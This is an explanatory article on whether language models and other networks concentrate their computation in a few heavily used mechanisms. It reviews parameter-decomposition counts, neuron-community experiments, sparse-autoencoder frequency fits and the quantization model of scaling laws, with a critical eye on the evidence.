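If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask equals r, which can remove any amount of the subcomponent. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6. The masked network should still make almost the same predictions as the original. The researchers measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

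VPD draws some values of r at random and chooses others with an adversarial search to make the masked network's predictions as bad as possible. Setting every r to 0 would remove all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once, which would miss pairs that cancel each other, like the parts adding 3 and −3 in the earlier example. The search can remove one member of such a pair and keep the other, so training has to mark both as important.

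Two penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low. For one subcomponent, let s be the sum of gᵖ over all positions in a batch of text. Then

penalty = s + ½ × s × log₂(1 + s)

The first term penalizes every use. Its exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty for an importance of 0.01 rises from 0.0001 to 0.16, which pushes small values to zero. The second term adds a larger penalty per use for subcomponents that the network needs often. It is meant to break up subcomponents that combine two unrelated jobs.

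### About 200 pieces per token

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They gave the method 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 matrices, excluding the embeddings. By the end, 9,972 were live, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 at each position.

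| Layer | Live subcomponents | Needed per position | Share of live subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

This is per-input sparsity, which the penalties reward. An average of 205 subcomponents per position is compatible with almost any degree of concentration across inputs, as three hypothetical patterns show. In the first, the same 205 subcomponents are necessary at every position. In the second, the k-th most used subcomponent is necessary at a fraction min(1, 30/k) of positions, so the top 30 are always necessary and the rest follow a power law with a rank exponent of 1. In the third, all 9,972 subcomponents are necessary equally often.

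| Hypothetical pattern | Needed per position | Always in use | Supply half of all use | Supply 80% of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 205 every time | 205 | 205 | 103 (1.0%) | 164 (1.6%) |
| min(1, 30/k) | 204 | 30 | about 335 (3.4%) | about 2,560 (26%) |
| All equally often | 205 | 0 | 4,986 (50%) | 7,978 (80%) |

The second pattern must have a flat top because no frequency can exceed 100 per cent. If the frequency at rank k were exactly 1/k, the total for all 9,972 subcomponents would be only 9.8 per position. This model's frequencies therefore cannot follow a pure power law with a rank exponent of 1, although they could still follow one beyond the first few dozen ranks.

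The online version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports how often a language model uses individual subcomponents. In layer 1, the model needs one subcomponent at 99.8 per cent of positions and another at 96.7 per cent. These two, out of 848 live subcomponents in the layer, account for about a tenth of all use there. The model uses a third subcomponent at 16 per cent of positions, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and one in layer 3 at more than 25 per cent. By contrast, at least six subcomponents in a single matrix are active mainly at the start of emoticons such as ":)".

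Use is therefore clearly uneven, which rules out the third pattern. The first doesn't fit either, because some live subcomponents are used only occasionally. But a handful of frequencies isn't enough to tell how closely the whole distribution resembles the second. Goodfire has released the code and the finished decomposition, so other researchers could plot every frequency and run the standard tests for a power law.

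### What the constantly used pieces do

The two most active subcomponents in layer 1, one in the matrix that produces queries and the other in the matrix that produces keys, together raise attention to the most recent tokens. When Braun and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Because the pair acts across several heads, counting important heads would not have identified it as one mechanism.

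What the pair contributes depends mainly on the distance between two tokens and little on what the tokens are, so it is useful as a default way of moving information in almost any text. Other subcomponents determine which information moves, and these vary much more. In layer 1, the matrix that produces the copied vectors has 226 live subcomponents, compared with 15 for queries and 48 for keys.

Another subcomponent, in the attention output of layer 3, seems to act as a bias, a constant that the block adds regardless of the input. Removing it essentially destroyed the model's ability to close an angle bracket. Braun and colleagues think this is probably because it sets the typical size of activations. It may resemble the massive activations described earlier, which a model needs but which can be held at a fixed value.

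VPD can't separate these cases because its masks shrink a subcomponent towards zero, so a subcomponent that always contributes the same vector will count as important at every position, like neuron A in the invented example. Causal importance also shows whether the model needs a subcomponent, but gives little information about how much. A subcomponent used everywhere might have only a small effect each time.

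A rough measure of interaction adds some evidence for a shared core. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how often pairs of subcomponents in an MLP block's first matrix contribute strongly to the same neurons at the same position. Most pairs hardly interacted, but a few subcomponents interacted with nearly all the others. The researchers call this investigation very preliminary, since it doesn't measure whether the interactions affect the output.

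### How the method shapes the counts

The frequency penalty favours splitting a often-used subcomponent into several that are each used less often. Suppose one subcomponent is necessary at half of the 32,768 positions in a batch, and VPD can divide it into two that are each necessary at a quarter. By the formula above, the split lowers the penalty by about 6 per cent. This incentive is mild, but it means the decomposition should, if anything, understate how often the busiest mechanisms recur. The subcomponents used at nearly every position are more convincing because they remained despite a penalty designed to break them up.

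Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, called latent splitting. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, several narrow latents may replace one broad one. For example, suppose one latent is active on 40 per cent of tokens and 40 others are active on 1 per cent each. The first accounts for half of all activity. If a larger dictionary splits it into four latents that are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, the largest share falls to an eighth, although the network hasn't changed.

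Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting in transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP block's output from its input. They compared a dictionary of about 4,000 latents with one eight times larger, counting two latents as a match if their output directions were similar enough. In the smaller dictionary, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one match in the larger one. The figure for VPD was 2.7 per cent after the same eightfold increase. The number of live VPD subcomponents also stayed about the same when the researchers raised the maximum number allowed, so the total of roughly 10,000 is not simply a result of that limit.

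The adversarial search explains the difference. A transcoder can replace a general mechanism with several specialised copies and switch on only the right one. In VPD, the adversarially chosen masks can also switch on any of the supposedly unneeded copies, and the combined output would then be wrong.

But VPD doesn't produce the same subcomponents every time. When the researchers repeated it with different random starting values, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. When only output vectors were compared, VPD scored 0.48, while transcoders trained in the usual way scored up to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the frequency of any one subcomponent depends partly on the run, and a claim about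 concentration should hold across several runs.

The figure of 205 may also be too low. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. The longer search had found combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal ruins the output. Yet requiring complete robustness would make the figure too high. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms produce small errors that mostly cancel, and a strong enough search could remove only the mechanisms whose errors are negative. The remaining errors would then add up, even though the model wasn't using any of these mechanisms. The frequencies in layer 1 may be especially unreliable, because Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition of that layer as "somewhat pathological".

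### How often latents are active

Power laws fitted to how often each latent in a sparse autoencoder is active have had rank exponents of 1.00 to 1.20, with R² between 0.87 and 0.89. With exponents in that range, the most active 1 per cent of latents in a dictionary of 10,000 would account for 53 to 75 per cent of all activity. But the fits are weak evidence for a power law, because a lognormal fitted nearly as well, with an R² of 0.82, and the measured frequencies fell faster in the tail than a power law would.

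If 50 of 10,000 latents are active on an average token and the rank exponent is 1, the formula would require the busiest latents to be active on more than 100 per cent of tokens. That is impossible, so the top 1 per cent must account for a smaller share of activations than the formula predicts.

Some latents, called dense latents, are active on a large share of tokens. Many of them seem to represent general properties, such as a token's position, its part of speech or how certain the next prediction is, rather than being faults in the autoencoder's training, as was once widely suspected. These properties could be useful for nearly every prediction, as could the constantly used subcomponents in VPD.

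### Groups of neurons that recur

The second direct test uses ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus some smaller collections. For each prompt, they estimated every MLP neuron's effect on the model's top prediction by multiplying the neuron's activation by its gradient.

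For each prompt, they kept the five neurons with the largest estimated effects in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together far more often than expected from their separate frequencies, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network of links into groups, which they call communities. Repeating this at six levels of detail gave thousands of communities with up to 128 neurons each.

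Seventeen neurons, which the researchers call "always on", were among the top five in their layer on more than 20 per cent of prompts. If all neurons had been selected equally often, each would have appeared on only 0.035 per cent of prompts. But the always-on neurons can't dominate the selections. They would fill about 2 per cent of the 150 places if each appeared on just over 20 per cent of prompts, and 11 per cent if all 17 appeared on every prompt. Even then, the other 133 places would go to neurons that each appeared on no more than 20 per cent of prompts.

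This is some of the best evidence against the strong claim, because it comes from a modern model and a large body of text. But it is based on rankings, so the always-on neurons could still have much larger effects than the others.

### Testing the communities

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. For a community and a set of layers, a prompt had to pass three tests:

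- Zeroing the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the community and the always-on ones changes it by no more than 0.2.

If a model was certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.7 would mean that the token's probability had dropped to about 50 per cent, and 0.2 would mean a drop to about 82 per cent. The second test is included because the third would be easy to pass in layers that contribute nothing.

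One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. Zeroing it on prompts ending in "an" gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Zeroing all 86,016 neurons in the six layers except these six and four always-on neurons gave 0.053. The six overlap in function, so removing any one made almost no difference. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

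For 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, some community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the same community had to pass over at least four layers together, and to 3.3 per cent when it had to pass over at least twelve. These explanations are partial because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working normally.

Some of this coverage doesn't depend on finding the right groups. In a smaller experiment, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real ones.

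### A few communities cover many prompts

The explained prompts are spread very unevenly across communities. At one level of detail, communities explained 5.7 per cent of prompts, and ten communities explained about 1.5 per cent, or about a quarter of the explained prompts. Those ten are fewer than 0.2 per cent of the more than 5,000 communities at that level that each explained at least ten prompts.

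Even so, the most used communities are relevant to few prompts. One of the ten most used is the community for "an", and all six of its neurons passed the tests together on 20,339 of the ten million prompts, about 0.2 per cent.

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort the communities by function. In the table below, a prompt counts as explained if at least one sorted community explains it.

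| Function | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Layout, punctuation and code | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing partial words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Recalling, copying or calculating | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

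A grammar community explains roughly five times as many prompts as the average community, and a topic community about a third as many. The labels may be inaccurate, but the pattern is plausible because rules about articles and plurals apply to text on any subject. The pattern also suggests that part of the unevenness comes from the text itself.

The method is poorly suited to finding a core that the whole model shares. It corrects for how often each neuron is selected, so neurons that are important everywhere form weaker links. It also removes the always-on neurons from every community and leaves them running in all three tests, so the tests can't measure their effect. At each level of detail, a neuron can belong to only one community, even if it contributes to many behaviours.

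The 90 per cent of prompts without an explanation are equally hard to interpret. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each prompt, so they would miss a mechanism that spans several positions. Some predictions may depend on small groups of neurons that the search missed, and others may depend on many neurons that each contribute a little. The researchers also left out the last two layers because important neurons there seemed less sparse, even on single prompts.

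### Different tasks, shared parts

Related tasks share mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers, both in plain sums and in questions about hours, weekdays and months. A community of 42 neurons across four layers supports multiplication in "2*8=", in finding the factors of 799 and in converting 112 kilometres to miles. The problems in each group look different but require the same arithmetic, so the overlap doesn't show that unrelated tasks share a core set of mechanisms.

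How much two circuits overlap can depend almost entirely on how researchers prune them. Braun and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind "her" in "The princess lost her crown" and "his" in "The prince lost his crown". With adversarial search, they found 150 for the first sentence and 160 for the second. Of the 150, 95 (63 per cent) also appeared at the same position in the other circuit. Without adversarial search, they found only six for each sentence, with none in common.

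The larger circuits are a better guide to which parts two tasks share. With only the six subcomponents for "her", the model gave that word a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when the adversarial search could vary the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The larger circuit kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of search. The six subcomponents were enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the alternatives. Aggressive pruning keeps the parts that distinguish one answer from another, so it may remove the parts that two tasks share.

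A circuit for an unrelated task suggests that some subcomponents are shared more widely. To predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >", the model needed 158 subcomponents, most of them apparently specialised for closing brackets and similar marks. But the circuit also included the layer 1 pair that directs attention to recent tokens, and a key subcomponent from layer 3 that also appears in the circuit for "her". The model needs that layer 3 subcomponent on almost every token. In both circuits it helps carry information forward from an earlier token, while more specialised subcomponents determine whether that information concerns gender or an open bracket.

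## Why would training make use so uneven?

The best-developed explanation is that text requires some skills far more often than others, so a network trained on text uses its mechanisms just as unevenly. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, which expresses this idea mathematically and connects it to how quickly language models improve with size. With the exponent commonly used at the time to describe that improvement, the quantization model implies a very long tail of mechanisms, with no small group dominating. Newer measurements of the exponent imply much stronger concentration, but other research has cast doubt on whether the exponent measures concentration at all.

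### Knowledge in discrete pieces

Larger models predict text better in a regular way. If N is the number of weights, the loss falls towards a floor roughly in proportion to N^−α, a pattern called a scaling law. Michaud and colleagues explain it with three assumptions. First, a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, such as a single fact or a rule for continuing a list of numbers. Second, it learns the most useful pieces first. Third, the frequency with which predictions need the k-th piece follows a power law:

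p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

Here ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. The rank exponent s is therefore 1 + α.

In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one piece. The loss on that token is b before the network learns the piece and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n pieces then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × Σ p_k, summed over all k above n

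Replacing the sum with an integral gives n^−α / (α ζ(1+α)), so

L(n) ≈ L∞ + C n^−α

where L∞ is a and C is (b − a) / (α ζ(1+α)). If every piece takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^−α.

The argument for data is similar. If a network needs τ examples that use a piece to learn it, the last piece it learns from D examples satisfies D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The loss falls with the same exponent in training steps if a piece that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. With α = 0.4, the predicted exponents are 0.4 for model size and 0.29 for data and steps.

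### An artificial task with the imbalance built in

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a dataset that meets its assumptions. Each example is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position indicates which of 500 tasks the network must perform. In each task, the network must determine whether three particular bits among the other 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. The k-th most common task appears with a frequency proportional to k^−1.4, so the most common task appears in 35 per cent of examples and the rarest in about one in 17,000.

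The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each task. The average loss across tasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. Networks with more neurons or more data learned more tasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The predicted exponents were less accurate. The measured exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because rare tasks took less time to learn than expected. A task ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. The exponent for network size was below the prediction when α was small and above it when α was large, perhaps because a wider network is also easier to train.

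The experiment confirms that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth scaling law. It can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built both the separate tasks and the power law into the data.

### Clustering the skills of a language model

In real language models, the separate pieces are much harder to see. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply between one size and the next, but on most it improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, most tokens must depend on several pieces, not just one as its simplest version assumes. The researchers acknowledge that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation.

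They looked for the pieces directly in Pythia-70M, the smallest model, by calculating the gradient of the loss on each of 10,000 tokens. The gradient is the direction of change to the weights that would alter the loss fastest. Two tokens that depend on the same mechanism should have similar gradients, so the researchers grouped tokens by the angle between their gradients. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. One cluster contained tokens that continued number sequences, whatever the numbers were.

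When they ranked the clusters by size, the slope between ranks 100 and 1,000 was 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, based on an exponent of 0.083 for the loss of the Pythia models. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two figures compatible. But on the artificial tasks, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave a slope of about 1.1. A method with an error that large can't distinguish the predicted distribution from a considerably steeper one.

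The choice of tokens is another weakness. The researchers clustered only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 90 per cent, and left out those it could predict by copying earlier text. Most of the average loss comes from much harder tokens, with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gives the right answer a probability between 3 and 0.1 per cent. The clusters therefore cover skills that even the smallest model had learned, and provide little information about what larger models learn.

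### What the exponent implies for dominance

If the theory is right, the frequencies p_k determine what share of total use the most-used mechanisms account for. In the simplest version, each use lowers the loss by the same amount, so a mechanism's share of use is also its share of the loss reduction. The table assumes infinitely many mechanisms.

| Source of the exponent | α | First 10 mechanisms | First 100 | First million | Mechanisms supplying half |
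|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, model size | 0.076 | 20% | 33% | 66% | about 5,200 |
| Pythia models, with a floor on the loss | about 0.16 | 37% | 56% | 90% | 43 |
| Slope of the Pythia-70M clusters | 0.24 | 50% | 71% | 97% | 10 |
| Recent fits for language | about 0.35 | 64% | 84% | 99% | 4 |

With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, the most common mechanism accounts for only 7 per cent of all use, the 100 most common for about a third, and the million most common for about two-thirds. It takes roughly 900 million mechanisms to account for 80 per cent. Although this distribution is a power law, it is so shallow and has such a long tail that it is evidence against a few dominant circuits.

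But 0.076 is probably too low. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and the theory's formula includes a floor, L∞. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that several earlier studies left out this floor when they fitted the exponent. Including it for the Pythia models nearly doubles the exponent. Their fit to data from DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave 0.35, and their own two-layer transformers gave about the same figure. At 0.35, only four mechanisms would account for half of all use.

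A piece's share of the loss reduction also depends on how much it lowers the loss each time it is used. In a variant that Michaud and colleagues describe, a piece needed on a fraction p of tokens lowers the loss by −log p each time, so rarer pieces lower it more per use. With α = 0.076, the first 100 pieces would still account for 33 per cent of use, but only 9 per cent of the loss reduction. For example, a mechanism for producing "the" is often useful, but a network without it could still guess "the" fairly well from how common the word is.

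The original prediction for the rank exponent, 1.08, is within the 1.00 to 1.20 range fitted to how often sparse autoencoder latents are active. This is weak support for the theory, because latents that responded only to single words would also have an exponent near 1, and no one has established that a latent corresponds to one of the theory's pieces. If the true α is 0.35, the theory predicts a rank exponent of 1.35, which is outside the range.

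### Scaling laws without an imbalance in the data

A more basic objection is that scaling laws can arise when nothing in the data follows a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 randomly connected nodes, with an average of 13 links each. Each step follows one of the current node's links, chosen with equal probability, and the transformer predicts the next node. No node is much more common than the others. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted less well in both cases.

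The natural pieces of knowledge in this task are each node's list of neighbours, and a network needs every list about equally often. Under the quantization model, each list learned would therefore lower the loss by about the same amount, and the loss would fall in a straight line with the number of lists learned until the network had learned them all. The experiment doesn't rule out the quantization model for language, but it shows that we can't infer uneven use from a scaling law alone. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might still develop in a transformer's activations when the data have none, but they leave this for future work.

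Another of their experiments shows how badly the inference can go wrong. They generated text from a table of how often each token follows another, and found a size exponent of 0.98. Under the quantization model, that exponent would mean that the first 100 mechanisms account for 99 per cent of all use. This is hard to believe, because the 100 most common words make up only about half of ordinary English, and each word has its own list of likely successors. It could be true only if a great many words shared the same few mechanisms.

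The exponents for size and data aren't related as the theory predicts either. If the size exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(1+α), which is always smaller.

| Models | Size exponent | Data exponent predicted from it | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Two layers, standard set-up | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Two layers, alternative set-up | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

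The alternative set-up uses different rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with a model's width, and it uses shorter texts and smaller batches. Under this set-up, the size exponent rose from 0.35 to 0.50, although both sets of models learned from web text. If the exponent reflected only how often text requires each skill, these changes should have made little difference.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the data exponent without referring to mechanisms. It starts from the strength of the association between two tokens, which falls as n^−β when they are n positions apart. In a dataset of P tokens, chance produces associations of about 1/√P. A model can learn only from associations stronger than this noise, so it can use context only up to a distance n* proportional to P^(1/(2β)).

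The other statistic is the uncertainty about the next token that remains when the previous n tokens are known. It falls towards its limit as n^−γ. Putting n* in place of n gives

L(P) − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. Doubling the usable context therefore takes 3.4 times as much data and removes about 20 per cent of the avoidable loss. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed, within the margin of error, with the measured loss of transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch.

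This is a harder test than any the quantization model has passed on language, because the researchers measured both statistics separately from the exponent they were predicting. But the models were small and used a context of only a few tens of tokens, and the theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. The theory also doesn't specify how the model divides the work internally, so it allows for discrete mechanisms with uneven use but doesn't require them.

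Other theories explain the power law differently. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes learning as a series of jumps over barriers. If barrier heights are exponentially distributed and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the crossing times follow a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work in which superposition alone produces a scaling law. They also cite proofs that the quantization model holds in some simplified settings, including the artificial parity tasks.

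In a January 2026 essay, Michaud concedes that researchers can't test the theory without an agreed way to decompose a network, because they would have to identify the pieces before counting how often the network uses each one. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues is a step towards such a method, but it produces different pieces on different runs.

### How training could add to the imbalance

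Even if text required every skill equally often, gradient descent could still produce uneven use. One reason concerns the earliest stage of training, when an active neuron's outgoing weights are random and it merely adds noise to the scores of possible next tokens. Suppose a neuron with activation h adds a random amount to each score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σh. For a large vocabulary of V tokens, the average loss is then approximately

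log V + ½ σ²h²

The second term grows with the activation h, so training lowers the loss by reducing h. In a ReLU network this pushes neurons towards zero, and a neuron that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient through its activation. It may stay at zero for the rest of training unless changes in earlier layers make it active again.

This argument explains some per-input sparsity, but it applies only until neurons have learned something useful. It doesn't imply that the same neurons stay active on every input, or explain why the SiLU models that Luo and colleagues trained became less sparse with more data while their ReLU models became sparser.

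Competition between mechanisms can concentrate computation more directly. When a model gives the right token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. Once one mechanism has raised p from 50 to 99 per cent, the gradient is 50 times smaller, so those tokens do little to train any other mechanism that could have done the same job.

A small early advantage can also grow during training. In an invented example, mechanisms A and B can both supply the same signal. Each contributes its incoming weight times its outgoing weight times a fixed factor for how well its input suits the task. This factor is 1 for A and 0.8 for B. All four weights start at 0.01, so A supplies 56 per cent of the signal. The gradient for each incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight and vice versa, so both grow faster as they get larger. By the time the two contributions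 add up to the target of 1, A supplies 89 per cent.

Similar feedback makes routers without a balancing penalty collapse onto a few experts. Among dense networks, OPT-2.7B shows uneven firing early in training, which fits this explanation, but the imbalance could also come from the text. Competition can't remove all redundancy, because GPT-2 small has backup heads as well as the heads whose work they can take over.

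The Adam training algorithm counteracts some of this by dividing each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still change at a reasonable rate. This may be one reason the networks, which were trained with Adam, learned the rare parity tasks faster than the theory predicted. How concentrated the computation is could therefore depend on the optimiser as well as the text, but measuring this would require training the same model on the same data with different optimisers.

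### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

Several studies from 2025 tracked how uneven influence developed during training. In *Emergent Specialization*, researchers fixed one neuron at a time in the last MLP block of Pythia-410M at its average activation and measured how much the loss on uncommon English words changed. They then ranked the neurons by the size of the change and plotted the results on logarithmic axes.

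The curve had three parts. In the middle, 11 per cent or so of the block's 4,096 neurons followed a roughly straight line, as a power law would. The top 1.7 per cent, or about 70 neurons, formed a plateau above that line, and the influence of the remaining 87 per cent fell off much faster. Early in training there was no plateau, and the line described the top neurons too. The plateau then rose gradually as the top neurons gained more influence than the power law would give them.

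The evidence for a power law in the middle part is weak. The middle part runs only from about rank 70 to rank 520, less than a factor of ten. The researchers identified the power law from the slope, without comparing it with other distributions. They also averaged the absolute change in loss, which treats helpful and harmful effects alike. A neuron that improves half of the predictions and worsens the other half by the same amount would rank high without reducing the average loss.

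The plateau neurons seem to work together without forming separate groups. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, found a plateau of around 1 per cent of neurons in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Pythia-1.4B, describing the plateau neurons' activations took 74 per cent as many independent directions as there were neurons, compared with 89 per cent for random neurons. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that the plateau neurons were no more divided into clusters than random neurons.

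One possible explanation is that a few neurons can adjust the scores of rare tokens as a group, based on their rarity. *Emergent Specialization* builds on earlier work that found neurons that adjust each token's score according to how common the token is. A neuron that shifts probability from common tokens to rare ones would affect the loss on every rare token, whatever its meaning. The plateau would then be a shared adjustment of the model's confidence, while the knowledge of which rare word comes next could be spread over many other neurons.

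The pattern also depends on the tokens tested. Liu and colleagues defined rare tokens as roughly the least frequent 15 per cent, after excluding extremely rare ones that behaved erratically. When they repeated the measurement on more common tokens, the plateau disappeared and influence declined smoothly from the first neuron.

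## Is concentration a general property of learned systems?

If learning itself produced concentration, it should appear in networks with different designs, data and learning rules, and be weaker or absent before training. The distributions should also have a similar shape, because almost any set of quantities is uneven to some degree. Uneven distributions appear in image models, game-playing programs and brains, but their shapes differ, and some of them appear without any learning.

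### Images and board games

*Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) found a skewed distribution in SigLIP2, a Google image model that divides each picture into 729 patches. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 18,432 latents on the patches. For each picture, they summed each latent's activations across the patches and kept the 16 latents with the largest totals. They then counted how many pictures each latent was kept for. Fits to seven collections, covering birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and food, gave rank exponents of 1.20 to 2.32, compared with 1.00 to 1.20 for latents in language models.

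As in language models, the fitted power law can't hold for the most common latents. The frequencies must add up to 16, the number of latents kept per picture, but with an exponent of 1.20 or more they would total less than 5.6 even if the top latent appeared in every picture. A lognormal can also produce R² values as high as those of the fits, which range from 0.917 to 0.973.

All seven collections used the same image model and autoencoder, so their results are not independent. Most of the collections also cover a narrow subject. A latent that responded to feathers would appear in nearly every picture of a bird and almost no picture of a car. Only 527 to 3,240 of the 18,432 latents appeared in each collection. The steep exponents may therefore reflect how alike the pictures are more than how the model works.

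*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied small networks trained with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions fell with rank as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.8 to 1.0.

Random play produced a similar curve, because games branch. In Connect Four, a player can choose from seven columns. If players choose at random and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the starting position occurs in every game, each of the 7 positions after the first move occurs in 1/7 of games, and each of the 49 positions after the second move occurs in 1/49. A position's frequency is roughly one divided by its rank, which is Zipf's law. The power law comes from the rules of the game and describes the network's inputs rather than its parts.

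The frequency of positions did affect what the networks learned. In Connect Four, their errors in predicting a game's outcome were smallest on the most common positions, although these come early in the game and take a conventional search program longest to solve. This fits the quantization model's idea that networks learn the most needed things first. But the error rose gradually as positions became rarer, without the sharp step that the simplest version of the model predicts. In Oware, a game in which players capture pieces until few remain, the largest network first improved on early positions and then got worse at them, while it kept improving on late ones. Frequency alone therefore didn't determine what it retained.

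### Firing before and after training

Training makes ReLU neurons fire less often. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained T5-Base, a Google language model. At the start, about half of its neurons fired on each token, because random weights give neurons positive and negative inputs equally often. By the end of training, an average of 2.7 per cent fired on each token.

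This per-input sparsity doesn't require meaningful data. Li, You and colleagues trained an image model on pictures of random noise and, separately, on real pictures with random labels. In both cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer were active. When they supplied an endless stream of new random pictures and labels, which the model could never memorise, the middle layers were denser, with roughly 10 to 20 per cent of neurons active. An uneven demand for skills in the data can't explain these results, because random data contain no skills to learn.

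They also counted how often each neuron in T5's first layer fired on about 410,000 tokens. Every neuron fired at least once, but 93.5 per cent fired on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, while a few fired on around half. Activity in this layer is therefore unevenly distributed among neurons across inputs, as well as sparse on each input.

*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) compares neuron use across inputs before and after training, in a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. The paper counts a neuron as used if it fires at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

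| Layer | Used in a batch before training | Used in a batch after training | Active on an average token after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.0% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Second | 93.2% | 79.3% | 6.8% |
| Third | 90.9% | 71.0% | 7.1% |
| Fourth | 89.0% | 73.0% | 6.4% |
| Fifth | 88.2% | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Last | 87.5% | 95.6% | 3.0% |

The first and last layers activate a similarly small share of their neurons on each token, but the last layer spreads its activity over more neurons across the batch. The neurons in use fire on an average of 31 per cent of tokens in the first layer but only 3 per cent in the last, where nearly every neuron fires at least once in the batch. Training concentrated activity in a minority of neurons in the first layer but brought more neurons into use in the last. A general tendency towards concentration would not produce opposite changes in two layers of the same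 network.

Even the untrained network did not spread its activity perfectly evenly. An eighth of the neurons in its last layer fired on none of the 8,192 tokens. A neuron that fired on a random half of the tokens would have had practically no chance of doing this. The vectors that reach this layer must already be similar enough to keep some neurons off for every token.

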